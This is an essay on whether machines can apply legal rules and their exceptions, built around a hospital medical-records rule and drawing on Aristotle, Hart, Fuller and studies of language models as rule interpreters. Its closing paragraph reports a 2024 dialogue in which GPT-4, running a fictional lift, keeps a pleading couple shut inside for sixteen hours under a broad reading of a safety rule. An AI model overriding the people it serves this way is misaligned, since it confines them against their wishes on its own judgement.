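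So the standard of correctness comes from people, but the machine may still meet it. Perhaps the system is more like the signpost than the walker, in which case it would be more accurate to say that the hospital applies the rule using the system. That description is reasonable and may matter a good deal for deciding who is responsible, but it doesn't affect whether the nurse in case A gets the record.

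Li (2026) draws a stronger conclusion in *Metis AI*, arguing that some tasks people perform entirely on computers resist reliable automation. One distinguishing feature of these tasks is "normative open texture", as when a researcher has to decide whether a project has made "reasonable progress" under the vague terms of a grant. In support, Li quotes the first half of section 201 but not the second. Li holds that the difficulty belongs to the task and that larger models will therefore not remove it.

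The quotation does not show that "reasonable progress" resists automation. Wittgenstein's examples are mostly number series such as 1, 3, 5, 7, which computers continue without trouble. The regress applies to odd numbers as much as to "reasonable progress", so something else must make "reasonable progress" harder. Li also says that a community's continuing practice fixes what a rule means in a new case, which is closer to the second half of the section. But a program could give the answers that the practice calls for, and testing would show whether it does.

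### Exceptions that nobody listed

The variety of cases may make it harder to apply exemption conditions without judgement. Aristotle observes in *Nicomachean Ethics* that law has to speak in general terms, but that on some matters no general statement is right in every case. He attributes the fault to the nature of human affairs, not to the law or the lawmaker. When the general words get a case wrong, he says, it is right to correct the omission by saying what the lawmaker would have said if he had been there. He calls this correction equity, and considers it better than the error that comes from speaking without qualification, though no better than justice itself.

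In the same discussion in *Book 5*, Aristotle explains that law does not settle everything because it is impossible to lay down a law about some things, so people need a decree for the particular occasion. He compares such a decree to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of each stone.

The medical-records rule needs this kind of correction in the following case, E. A patient collapses on a ward at night. The doctor is giving chest compressions and shouts to the ward clerk to look up the patient's allergies. The clerk is not a registered clinician, and the patient is unconscious and cannot consent. Under the four-line program from the previous section, both ways of proving an exemption fail, so the system refuses her access. The system correctly applies the rule as written, but almost nobody, including the people who wrote the rule, would want her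 to obey it here.

A programmer could add an exemption:

```
exempt(x, p)  if  unconscious(p)
```

This lets the clerk in, but it also opens the file to the patient's estranged husband, who has found an unlocked terminal. So the programmer tries again:

```
exempt(x, p)  if  unconscious(p) and emergency(p) and staff(x)
```

Now the husband stays out. A porter who is curious about a famous patient gets in, provided the patient is in a bad enough way. Meanwhile the system still refuses the clerk if the patient is awake but delirious. The new line is over-inclusive in one direction and under-inclusive in the other, and each further condition is likely to bring its own surprises. The programmer could instead write a single line that covers everything:

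```
exempt(x, p)  if  necessary_to_protect_life(x, p)
```

A general clause that allows access to a record whenever an emergency makes it necessary covers every emergency. But each time someone relies on the clause, somebody has to decide on the spot whether it is necessary for this person to see this record, and a program cannot look that up. A list of specific exemptions can be checked mechanically, but it will leave some cases out. Legislators often choose the general clause. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, permits the use of health data when it is necessary to protect someone's vital interests and the patient is incapable of consenting.

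In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell turned Aristotle's observation into an attack on the deductive picture of practical reasoning, in which a good person's conduct must follow from a set of principles, as a decision follows in the legal syllogism. He denies that any such set exists. However carefully a thoughtful person wrote down what kindness requires, cases would arise in which applying the code mechanically would strike her as wrong. This need not mean she had changed her mind, because no universal formula could have captured her view of kindness in the first place. She has a sensitivity to what each situation calls for, which she acquired through upbringing and which works more like perception than proof.

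McDowell argues that the deductive picture seems compulsory because of a prejudice about rationality, that a person can go on in the same way from case to case only if a statable rule guides her. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a number series against this prejudice. Even someone repeatedly adding two has no inner mechanism that guarantees the next step. Her confidence, like everyone's, rests on reactions that people share. McDowell argues that if this is good enough for arithmetic, it is unfair to demand more of ethics.

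There are two reasons to be cautious about applying McDowell's argument to machines. First, he writes about virtue, which nobody enacted, whereas a hospital's rule is already a formula. His argument applies directly to the purpose behind the rule, the decent treatment of patients, and it applies to the rule itself only if those who use the rule must always serve that purpose. Second, he shows at most that no one can state the whole of a good person's sensitivity as a set of principles. That counts against a hand-written list of exemptions, but a system that learns from examples doesn't need such a statement. Whether it would acquire anything like the right sensitivity is an empirical question that his argument leaves open.

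### Accepting wrong results on purpose

A lawmaker can accept all this and still prefer the list. Every general rule gets some cases wrong, and so does every person with discretion. The lawmaker may reasonably choose the rule's errors because people can foresee them. Schauer takes a similar view of unwritten exceptions.

Suppose the hospital receives 100,000 requests a year, and a strict program wrongly refuses the ten that come from people in the clerk's position. If staff could override a refusal whenever they saw good reason, nine of the ten would get through, but so would 200 people who had wrongly convinced themselves that they had good reason to read a colleague's file. The strict program makes ten mistakes and the flexible arrangement makes 201. But the hospital may well prefer the flexible arrangement if a missed allergy can kill and most of the snooping does little harm.

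The lawmaker's reply is therefore strong where wrong results do little harm and planning matters, as with a filing deadline that shuts out a claim delivered an hour late. It is much weaker for case E. It also works only if the lawmaker chose to accept the wrong results. The hospital's managers accepted the clerk's refusal if they thought about emergencies and still decided that only clinicians should ever open a file, but not if they never considered emergencies.

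Aristotle's test allows for both. The test is what the lawmaker would have said about the case, and a lawmaker who valued predictability highly enough would have said "refuse", leaving no omission to correct. Nor does Aristotle assume that flexibility always favours the person who asks. His equitable person takes less than his due even when the law is on his side, so equity may lead the nurse in case A to leave a sensitive file closed although the rule lets her open it.

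Someone still has to find out which kind of lawmaker wrote the rule. But a lawmaker can settle that question by adding "even in an emergency" to the text, and a program can then apply the rule exactly as intended. The argument from unlisted exceptions shows that a fixed list will sometimes give bad results, but a machine that applies the list may still be applying the rule.

### Application as a normative act

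Ronald Dworkin would have objected that this last distinction treats "the rule" as already settled. One of his favourite cases was *Riggs v. Palmer* (New York, 1889). Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his estate and might have changed his will. The statute set out what made a will valid but listed no exception for murderers. The majority refused to let Elmer inherit, on the principle that no one should profit from his own wrong, while a dissenting judge would have followed the statute's words.

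In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin points out that both sides claimed to be following the statute but disagreed about what it required when properly understood. In his account, a judge settles such a question by looking for the reading that fits the existing law and shows it in its best moral light. The dissenting judge was doing this too, because he needed a reason to think that literal reading was the better way to treat wills. Dworkin extends the point to easy cases, which he regards as hard cases with obvious answers. On this view, applying the words as they stand always involves a judgement about what the law ought to be taken to mean, even when nobody makes that judgement consciously.

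This supports the claim that every application rests on a value judgement, but it is less clear that someone must make that judgement each time. A hospital could decide, for good reasons, that its staff should read the access rule literally, and then leave the thousands of routine requests to software. Dworkin also believed that even hard cases usually have right answers, and he imagined a judge with superhuman powers, Hercules, who could find them. His view does not rule out a machine that reaches the same answers.

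The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that applying a text is part of understanding it. His model is a judge, who understands a statute by understanding what it requires in the case before her, and whose decision makes its meaning more definite. Gadamer draws on Aristotle's discussion of equity to claim that a judge who relaxes the strict law in a suitable case finds the better law rather than weakening it. If this is right, a programmer cannot extract the complete meaning of "informed consent" and then hand it to a machine to apply, because part of that meaning does not exist until someone decides cases like the sedated patient's.

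Gadamer's claim is persuasive as an account of case C but hard to believe of case A. Even Zieliński would concede that applying the rule to the ten-thousandth nurse on the ward's treatment list adds nothing to anyone's understanding of "clinician". The claim describes how rules develop over time better than it describes each use of a rule.

In "Law as Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence" (2018) and later work on what she calls code-driven law, the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt argues that the openness of written language is useful. Because a rule can be read in more than one way, the people it affects can contest the official reading, and a court can hear both sides. Code fixes the reading in advance and applies it immediately, which merges rule-making, enforcement and adjudication, three functions that the rule of law keeps separate.

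Hildebrandt's worry would remain even if the code were always right. The doctor in case B says that he has been treating his neighbour informally. Suppose he is wrong about what "treating" means and the system is right to refuse him. He has still had no chance to argue the point before anyone able to change the outcome. The hospital could give him that chance by letting him appeal to a person. This would answer a large part of Hildebrandt's objection, and she has herself called for lawyers and engineers to build legal protection into the design of such systems. Her argument is therefore a reason to keep decisions open to challenge, not to have a human make every decision.

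### Right answers without authority

The claim that machines would get answers wrong is separate from the claim that their answers would lack authority. The same distinction applies to human decisions. Someone impersonating a judge may reach the decision the law requires, but it binds nobody. A real judge's order binds the parties until a higher court reverses it, even if she misread the statute. Showing that a machine is accurate therefore does not show that anyone should treat its decisions as authoritative.

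Avery (2026) builds on this distinction in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, calling accuracy, bias and transparency "easy" problems because people can at least imagine what would solve them. The "hard" problem is whether law made by AI could have the authority of law even if the AI reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly. The issue hardly arises for many other tasks, because most people are content if a machine performs an operation or a calculation correctly. Law may be different if its authority depends partly on people deliberating together and answering to one another.

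Avery mainly discusses statutes and judicial opinions, and a system that opens or closes medical files makes no law. But part of the argument, taken from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, also covers ordinary decisions. Pasquale holds that due process requires communication between persons. If a woman goes to court to contest a small fine, an AI system could process her statement, apply the rules flawlessly and issue a correct decision. Avery thinks she is also promised a person who will listen, weigh what she says, explain the result and take responsibility for it.

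The main objection comes from legal positivism, the view that a law's validity depends on its source, not its merits. A positivist will say that if the legislature authorises a machine to decide small fines, the machine's decisions are as valid as any clerk's. Avery replies in a footnote that this objection concerns formal validity and doesn't address the practices through which law becomes legitimate in the eyes of the people it governs. The distinction is fair, but it also means that much of the hard problem depends on what people will accept.

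Avery has some evidence on that point from experiments first published in 2025. Participants read about a court deciding what a statute allowed people to do in a public park. In one version the court deliberated unaided, in another it used AI for research, and in a third AI did the research and drafted the opinion, which the court merely approved. The ruling's text was the same in all three versions. Participants who learned that AI had done the research and drafting rated the opinion much lower in moral authority, power to shape moral beliefs and connection with social norms. AI research alone also lowered the ratings, but by less. Experiments with statutes gave similar results.

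Avery acknowledges that the studies are few, rely on surveys and use modest samples. The experiments also do not cleanly separate doubts about authority from doubts about accuracy. Although the wording was identical, participants could not check whether the ruling was legally correct, so those who trusted it less when AI wrote it may have thought it more likely to be mistaken.

They also measure whether people regard a ruling as authoritative, not whether it is. Avery tries to connect the two by comparing two apples that look and taste alike, one of which gives an observer no sense at all that it is food. Avery suggests that a reasonable observer might conclude that this one is not really an apple, but it seems more natural to conclude that something is wrong with the observer. Attitudes to machines may also change with familiarity, and a theory that ties authority closely to present attitudes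 would imply that authority changes with them.

The stronger part of the case concerns what institutions owe the people they make decisions about. Li, who otherwise stresses what AI cannot do, says that even a task that is trivial for a computer may require a named person to answer for the result, because law and professional practice assign responsibility that way. A hospital can meet this requirement by having an official adopt the system's decisions as her own, but only if she can understand and reverse them. If she approves a thousand refusals a day without reading them, the doctor in case B can complain to a named official, but nobody has considered what he said in his application.

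### A perfectly accurate system

If a system always gave the answer that careful, well-informed people would settle on, it would refuse the doctor, admit the clerk during the emergency and decide the sedated patient's case correctly. The regress would be no objection to this system, because its chain of rules would stop somewhere, as everyone's does, and by hypothesis it would stop in the right places. Unlisted exceptions would be no objection either, because the system would recognise them. Aristotle and McDowell give good reason to doubt that anyone could build such a system from a list of conditions, but that is a doubt about how to build it.

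Gadamer would question whether the description makes sense for cases that nobody has settled yet. If deciding such a case helps determine what the rule means, there is no complete set of right answers for the system to match. This is a serious problem for case C but a negligible one for case A.

The argument from authority is the only one that still counts against the system if all its answers are right. How strong it is depends on the decision. The nurse in case A gets the record she wants, so she has no need for a hearing. The doctor in case B is refused, and he has a claim to put his argument to someone who can answer it, even if the refusal is correct.

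## The case for automating clear cases and referring the rest

Nobody disputes that the nurse in case A should see the record, while case C, with the sedated patient, needs careful attention. A hospital could let software handle requests like the nurse's and send requests like case C to a person. People who favour this arrangement accept that applying an exemption sometimes requires judgement but deny that it always does. They have to explain what makes a case clear and how a system can recognise one.

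### Core and penumbra

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in "Verifiability" (1945), where he distinguished it from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people use it loosely, and a paint manufacturer can fix that by publishing a colour chart. Chemists have exact tests for gold, so "gold" isn't vague in this way. But suppose a substance passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. The existing tests wouldn't settle whether to call it gold, and adding a test for radiation wouldn't cover other surprises.

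The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about law in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). He imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is debatable whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart held that a general word must have standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not use it to tell one another what a rule requires. He called these instances the core of settled meaning and the debatable cases around them the penumbra.

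Hart developed the idea in *The Concept of Law* (1961), drawing on work by Waismann and Wittgenstein that Bix traces. He argued that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not fully decided what they want. Those who banned vehicles from the park were thinking of cars and wanted peace and quiet. They never considered a toy car with an electric motor, so they never decided how much quiet to give up for the children who would enjoy it. Someone has to make that choice when a toy car arrives. In plain cases, by contrast, the general words "seem to need no interpretation", which Hart attributed to people's agreement about how to classify familiar, recurring things.

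Some critics of legal reasoning have claimed that the law never settles a case, which would leave no core. Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, replies that one easy case is enough to refute them. His example of an easy case is whether the opening paragraph of his own abstract slanders the novelist Gore Vidal. He calls the law determinate in a case if only one result fits the legal materials. By that test, the nurse in case A is determinately a clinician, but a medical student shadowing a doctor on the ward belongs in the penumbra.

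### Fuller's truck

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller denied that words alone could create a core of clear cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is as much a vehicle as any car, yet Fuller expected readers to see that the rule against vehicles doesn't forbid it. He thought cars are clearly forbidden only because everyone understands what the rule is for.

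Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a late train falls asleep sitting upright at three in the morning. Another man has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Read literally, the rule applies only to the passenger, though a sensible official would want it to apply only to the man with the pillow.

In "A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park" (2008), Schauer says Fuller took Hart to mean that the ordinary meanings of individual words fix a rule's core. Schauer also points out that Fuller has a lot to prove, because he insists that nobody can ever tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose, whereas Hart's theory of law requires only that some possible rules can be identified without moral reasoning.

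Andrei Marmor defends Hart in *Interpretation and Legal Theory* (second edition, 2005) by separating what a rule means from whether an official should apply it. Anyone who knows English can see that the truck is a vehicle. The truck is a good example only because readers first see that the words cover it and then feel that enforcing them would be silly. But Hart himself accepted, in the introduction to his *Essays in Jurisprudence and Philosophy* (1983), that a rule's obvious purpose can help to settle what it covers, so a word may mean something different in a rule than it does elsewhere.

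Marmor's reply preserves the core, but it doesn't justify letting a machine decide every core case. Suppose a nurse is treating her estranged husband and opens his record to find his new address. She is a registered clinician treating that patient, so she meets the condition as plainly as the truck counts as a vehicle. The exemption never covered her if Fuller is right, and even if Marmor is right that it does, somebody still has to ask whether the hospital should honour it. Either way, a system that identifies clear cases by the wording alone will give her access without consulting anyone.

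### How people apply rules when text and purpose conflict

Hart and Fuller both relied on what readers would find obvious. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested this with volunteers recruited through social media. In one study, 200 people, about half of them with legal training, read about rules against shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. They were told each rule's text and purpose, and the study varied whether the conduct violated the text, the purpose, both or neither. For example, wearing clean new shoes in the house violates only the text of the shoe rule, while walking in with muddy bare feet violates only its purpose.

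Participants saw a violation in 93 per cent of cases where the conduct went against both the rule's text and its purpose, and in 4 per cent of cases where it went against neither. They saw one in 62 per cent of cases where the conduct broke only the text and in 22 per cent where it defeated only the purpose. This favours Hart, since Fuller's view predicts that purpose would matter more than text. But in more than a third of the text-only cases, participants saw no violation.

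Only the ban on vehicles did not fit the pattern. Its text-only case involved a toy car, and participants mostly denied that a toy car was a vehicle, so they did not face the conflict in Fuller's truck example. The preference for text also depended on how the researchers asked. In a further study with 364 people, participants rated text-only and purpose-only violations almost equally, at 3.46 and 3.54 on a seven-point scale. When they also had to say whether the person was morally to blame, the ratings were 4.58 and 3.45. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that people stick more closely to a rule's wording when they can express their disapproval separately.

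Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues extended this work to 15 countries in "Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism" (2022). They again found that people generally relied more on a rule's letter than on its spirit, though how much more varied widely between countries. Legal experts relied on the letter more than laypeople did.

These results can guide system design, though they don't show who was right about the nature of law. Nearly everyone agrees when text and purpose give the same answer, and people divide when the two conflict. A designer who wants to automate only clear cases should therefore look for those in which text and purpose agree. They agree for the nurse in case A but conflict for the nurse looking for her husband's address, although the register and the treatment list contain the same entries for both.

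Struchiner and colleagues also tried 24 borderline cases on 175 people, and the results suggest another way to detect a penumbra. Everyone who judged a case about a 60 km/h speed limit gave it the maximum score for a violation. People disagreed widely about a driver who dictated messages to his phone under a law against sending texts while driving. Only about ten people judged each case, but a hospital could use the same method on a larger scale. It could ask staff how they would decide typical requests and automate only the types on which they agree.

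### Which rules suit a machine

Surden (2011), in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis*, looks at recurring legal situations instead of single cases. He argues that computers can reach legal conclusions only where the outcome is relatively determinate, meaning people can predict it before an official decides, though determinacy alone is not enough. His main example is American income tax, where software such as TurboTax has long applied much of the tax code to facts that users supply. At the other extreme, he finds it hard to imagine a computer deciding most free speech disputes.

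In Surden's account, a law is more determinate when officials have fewer choices to make, for instance about which laws apply, how to classify the facts and whether to make exceptions. His example is a building code that requires at least one window in every bedroom to be 20 inches wide. Hardly anyone disagrees about what a window is, although a wall of glass bricks might be disputed, and the width can be measured. If an architect has labelled part of an electronic drawing as a window, software can check the rest. Surden calls the label a "captured legal assertion". The architect has done the subsumption, and the program relies on it, just as the hospital's system relies on whoever entered the nurse on the treatment list.

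A vague standard can also become checkable if people adopt a precise rule for complying with it. American guidelines on disabled access prohibit door handles that require "tight grasping". Surden imagines an industry body that tests handles and certifies particular models, so that software need only look up the model number. The certificate is then a proxy for the standard. Surden judges a proxy by how often it gives the same result as the standard, and he accepts that they will sometimes differ.

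Surden's thesis works better for individual conditions than for whole areas of law. The medical-records rule contains both "registered", which is about as determinate as a legal term can be, and the less determinate "informed". Even a very determinate rule may have an exemption that the machine applying it cannot detect. A red-light camera records the colour of the light and the position of the vehicle, and Surden acknowledges that it may ticket an ambulance on its way to an emergency. He therefore treats the camera's result as a provisional conclusion that somebody has to be willing to revisit.

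*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) offers a different way to divide the work, based on economics. It defines a rule as a law whose content lawmakers settle before people act, and a standard as one whose content an official settles afterwards. For example, "no more than 65 miles per hour" is a rule and "no unsafe speeds" is a standard. Rules usually take more effort to create because somebody has to work out the answers in advance, while standards usually take more effort to use because everyone who relies on them has to work out the answer again.

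Rules suit situations that arise often. Suppose a hospital could spend £50,000 on detailed rules about what proves consent, after which each request would cost £1 to check. A bare standard of "informed consent" would cost £5,000 to draft and £10 of staff time per request. Either would cost £55,000 for 5,000 requests, and the rules would be cheaper only above that number. The hospital may therefore sensibly have rules for routine operations and a standard for the rare patient who signs under sedation.

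Kaplow also separates when a rule's content is decided from how detailed the rule is. Lawmakers can write complicated rules, so a rule settled in advance need not be crudely over-inclusive. But they can add detail only for situations they foresee, and open texture concerns unforeseen situations.

In *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, Raban rejects another common argument for rules, that bright-line rules are more predictable in practice than standards such as reasonableness or good faith. A patient who has clearly told her doctor to share her file might be more surprised by a rule that only one form counts as consent than by a standard based on whether she agreed.

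Governments that publish official rules in machine-readable form, a practice known as "rules as code", generally accept this division of labour. In the OECD report *Cracking the Code* (2020), Mohun and Roberts regard rules that call for discretion or judgement as poor candidates for coding and expect people to keep making those decisions. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act similarly lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

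Such a limit applies to whole provisions rather than individual cases. It can stop a machine from assessing "good character" at all, but it cannot distinguish an ambulance from the other vehicles that run a red light.

### Deciding which cases are clear

If a person had to read every request to see whether it was clear, automation would save little work. The system therefore has to sort the requests itself, using whatever it has on record. Hospitals could use three methods:

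- *Trigger facts.* A designer lists facts that send a request to a person, such as a recent sedative.
- *A confidence threshold.* The system estimates how likely it is that the condition holds and refers the request if the estimate is neither high nor low enough.
- *A right to review.* The system decides every request, and anyone affected can ask a person to look again.

The first system to consider records only whether the requester is registered. In case B, no trigger fact appears on record, because the system has no field for who is treating whom. The request looks like thousands of others from registered staff, so the system opens the neighbour's file.

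A confidence score doesn't help. Suppose 98 of every 100 requests from registered staff come from people who are treating the patient. A well-calibrated system, one whose estimates match the actual frequencies, will give each request a probability of 98 per cent, including the doctor's in case B. If the hospital refers only requests below 95 per cent, nobody will review any of them, and two in every hundred will be wrongly approved.

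A right to review also fails, because the doctor got what he asked for and the neighbour does not know he asked. Yet case B is hardly a penumbral case once all the facts are known. The doctor is not treating the neighbour, and any informal advice about blood pressure gives him at best a weak argument that he is. The system goes wrong because it lacks a fact, and none of the three methods detects that the fact is missing.

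Now give the system the treatment list, the signed forms and the nursing notes:

| Method | Case A: nurse on the ward | Case B: doctor and neighbour | Case C: form signed under sedation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger facts | Opens the file | Refers the request if "not on the treatment list" is a trigger | Refers the request if "recent sedative" is a trigger |
| Confidence threshold | Opens the file | Probably refuses without referral | Refers the request only if the sedative lowers the estimate enough |
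| Right to review | Opens the file | Refuses, and the doctor can ask for review | Opens the file, and the patient can object if she finds out |

The list of triggers does best here, but only because its designer had cases B and C in mind. It has the same weakness as a list of exemptions, since nobody can list every fact that might make a request unusual. A designer can compensate by choosing broad triggers. If 3 per cent of the hospital's 100,000 yearly requests come from staff who are not on the treatment list, referring all of them would mean about eight referrals a day, which seems manageable. This would also catch a doctor who has rushed in from another ward, but not the nurse looking for her husband's address.

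Thresholds create a different problem. Licato (2021), in *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*, imagines a guard robot that enforces a ban on vehicles in a park. It turns away mini-mopeds that it scores as 50.01 per cent likely to be vehicles and ignores those at 49.99. Referring cases near the middle would solve this. But the robot also blocks an ambulance, and referral would probably not have helped there, because an ambulance is clearly a vehicle. The score measures how likely something is to be a vehicle, not whether there is a good reason to let it through.

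A right to review is useful because people often know things about their own cases that no designer anticipated. German tax law lets taxpayers raise such facts before the decision as well as after it. A taxpayer who thinks her return needs human review can explain why in a special text field, which takes the return out of fully automatic processing. The General Data Protection Regulation also gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions.

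But review catches wrongful refusals far more reliably than wrongful exemptions, because people who are refused know it and have a reason to complain. Someone who wrongly receives an exemption has no reason to complain, and the person the prohibition was meant to protect may never hear of it. A hospital can reduce this imbalance by telling patients whenever someone opens their record, which would give the neighbour in case B a chance to object.

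Even people who know about a decision may not challenge it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite Australia's Robodebt scheme as a documented case of automated decisions causing large-scale harm without adequate legal control. The scheme divided welfare recipients' annual income evenly across the year and treated the result as their actual fortnightly earnings. People with irregular work could therefore appear to have received too much in benefits. They could dispute the resulting debts, but many paid money they did not owe.

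### Measuring the errors that nobody refers

A hospital might report that its staff agreed with the system in 99 per cent of the requests they reviewed. That figure would not cover requests like case B, which nobody reviewed. To know whether the sorting works, the hospital needs the rate of wrong decisions among the cases the system never referred.

The hospital can estimate that rate by investigating a random sample. Suppose the system refers 3,000 of its 100,000 requests and decides the other 97,000 alone. If the hospital examines 300 of those and finds no errors, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent, which still allows for up to 970 wrong decisions a year. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, it would have to examine about 3,000 requests and find no errors. It should also count wrongly opened files separately from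 wrongful refusals, because a low overall rate could hide a high rate of one or the other.

The investigators need more information than the system had. If they look only at the register, they will approve the doctor's request in case B just as the system did, so they have to ring the ward or ask the neighbour. For requests like case C, they also have to decide what counts as an error. If careful investigators often disagree about a type of request, the hospital has good reason to refer all requests of that type. The hospital should run the same check on its human clerks, because the system may make mistakes but still make fewer than the clerks do.

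German tax law already requires part of this approach. Tax offices may use automated risk management to choose which returns an official examines, but they must also select enough returns at random for full examination.

Without such checks, official acceptance is weak evidence of accuracy. Surden supports his claim about tax software by noting that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) routinely accepts the software's conclusions, but the IRS audits only a small fraction of returns. If a taxpayer labels a family holiday as a business trip, the software will calculate the deduction correctly from that label, and the IRS will probably accept it.

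## The case that language models can do the interpreting

A language model given the nursing notes may refuse access in case C because of the sedative, even though nobody wrote a rule about sedatives. People who hold the fourth position conclude that "algorithms cannot interpret" was true only of older systems.

Using language models to interpret exemptions is most attractive where lists of exemptions fail. In case E, for example, a ward clerk needs to know an unconscious patient's allergies. The text used to train a language model includes many discussions of emergencies, nosy colleagues and the purpose of medical privacy, so the model might well give the clerk access and refuse the curious porter.

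*Generative Interpretation* (2024), by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, makes the best-known version of this case, using contract disputes as case studies. Courts often ask what a contested phrase means to ordinary speakers. A judge who relies on her own sense of the language is consulting only one speaker, and better evidence costs money. A language model is trained on text that shows how very many people use words, so its output might give a court cheap evidence of ordinary meaning. Arbel and Hoffman call the method "good enough for many cases", as quoted in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), in which Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein reject the argument. Supporters also hope that an automated process will be free of individual judges' biases.

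Some judges have consulted language models. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, though the point did not decide the case, as University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* notes. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes another judge, Joshua Deahl, who tested a claim about common knowledge by asking a model whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day.

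Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey research that draws on law to design AI systems. Law can supply rules for the systems to obey and institutions for developers to copy, but its methods of interpretation are most relevant here. Lawyers have long applied general words to cases that nobody foresaw, using precedent, arguments from purpose, and canons of construction, which are rules of thumb such as "give every word some effect". Kolt and colleagues suggest adapting these methods for AI systems that have to follow written principles. They think current systems can't yet make the complex normative judgements that reasoning from precedent requires, but they expect this to improve.

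Whether a model "can interpret" depends on the standard. A hospital might want different models to reach the same result, the results to match those of competent people, or a result that others are bound to accept. Meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee meeting the others. Five models trained on similar text may all make the same mistake, and a model that matches the best judges still holds no office that would oblige others to accept its results.

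### Agreement between models

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how far models agree about what a rule requires. They took 56 rules from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published in 2023 for its model Claude, and rephrased each as a requirement, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." They then randomly sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and had five models judge whether the chatbot's responses complied with the rules. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and Alibaba, Google and Meta had released them between mid-2024 and spring 2025. To limit computation, the models judged all 56 rules on only 1,000 of the conversations, and judged the full 5,000 only for the five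 rules they disagreed on most.

For each conversation they calculated the entropy of the five verdicts, which measures how evenly the panel is divided. If *p* is the share of models that answer "yes", the entropy is

*H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)*

When the panel votes 5–0, *H* is 0. When it votes 3–2, *p* is 0.6 and *H* is about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for an even split. A 4–1 vote gives 0.72, so many votes with a single dissenter can produce a fairly high average.

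On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The two highest rates of disagreement were 94 per cent, on whether the response recognised "a right to universal equality", and 86 per cent, on whether it showed "a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The rates were much lower for the rules about opposing torture and slavery (24 per cent) and respecting freedom of thought and religion (21 per cent).

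Five people tossing fair coins would also fail to agree about 94 per cent of the time, with an average entropy of 0.83, against the panel's 0.81 on the equality rule. But the models weren't guessing, because He and colleagues ran them on settings that always select the most likely output. Consistent differences in how models read a rule can look like chance. Most of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with equality. If three models pass any response that treats nobody unfairly, while two require an explicit statement about equal rights, the panel will split 3–2 on every recipe and every piece of computer code.

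Another of their results supports this explanation. When they gave one of the five models twelve different instructions on how to read the rules, its verdicts on the equality rule hardly changed, so it interpreted that rule consistently. The other four probably did too, but the interpretations differed between models.

The figures don't carry over directly to exemption conditions, because these rules are broad principles. "A registered clinician treating that patient" is far narrower than "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and "informed consent" is probably somewhere in between. In the test with twelve reading instructions, the most stable rules included fairly narrow prohibitions on threats, insults and medical advice. The samples also differ, because few people chatting with a bot raise any question about humanity's benefit, while everyone who relies on an exemption has to show that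 it applies, and some try to stretch it.

### Reading instructions and rewritten rules

Legal systems reduce disagreement by telling judges how to read a law or by amending the law, and He and colleagues tried both. To test the first, they gave the whole panel twelve reading instructions, one at a time. One told the models to follow the ordinary meaning of the words strictly, another told them to serve the rule's purpose, and the other ten adapted canons that American lawyers use. The table shows the average entropy for the five rules the panel had disagreed on most.

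| What the response must do | No instruction | Best result | Instruction that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | Treat anything missing from a list as excluded |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | Give every word some effect |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | Treat anything missing from a list as excluded |
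| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | Serve the purpose, or reconcile the rule's parts |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 | Reconcile the rule's parts |

The instructions helped, but much disagreement remained. With the best instruction, the average for the rule on equality was about 0.54, which is what a panel would average if it split 4–1 in three conversations out of four and agreed in the rest. No instruction worked best for every rule. An instruction to serve the purpose worked very well for the rule on assumptions about the user but made no real difference to the rule on human control, where the average went from 0.64 to 0.66.

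Whoever tells a model how to read a rule also makes an interpretive choice. A model told to follow the ordinary words would keep Fuller's memorial truck out of the park, while one told to serve the rule's purpose would probably let it in. A hospital that tells its model how to read the access rule is therefore siding with either Hart or Fuller. Leaving the instruction out doesn't avoid the choice, because all five models tended towards broad readings by default.

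Broad readings of rules can go badly wrong. In a 2024 dialogue reproduced by He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic and a lockdown, the model kept them shut in the lift. Sixteen hours into the story, with one of them crying, it still kept the doors closed.

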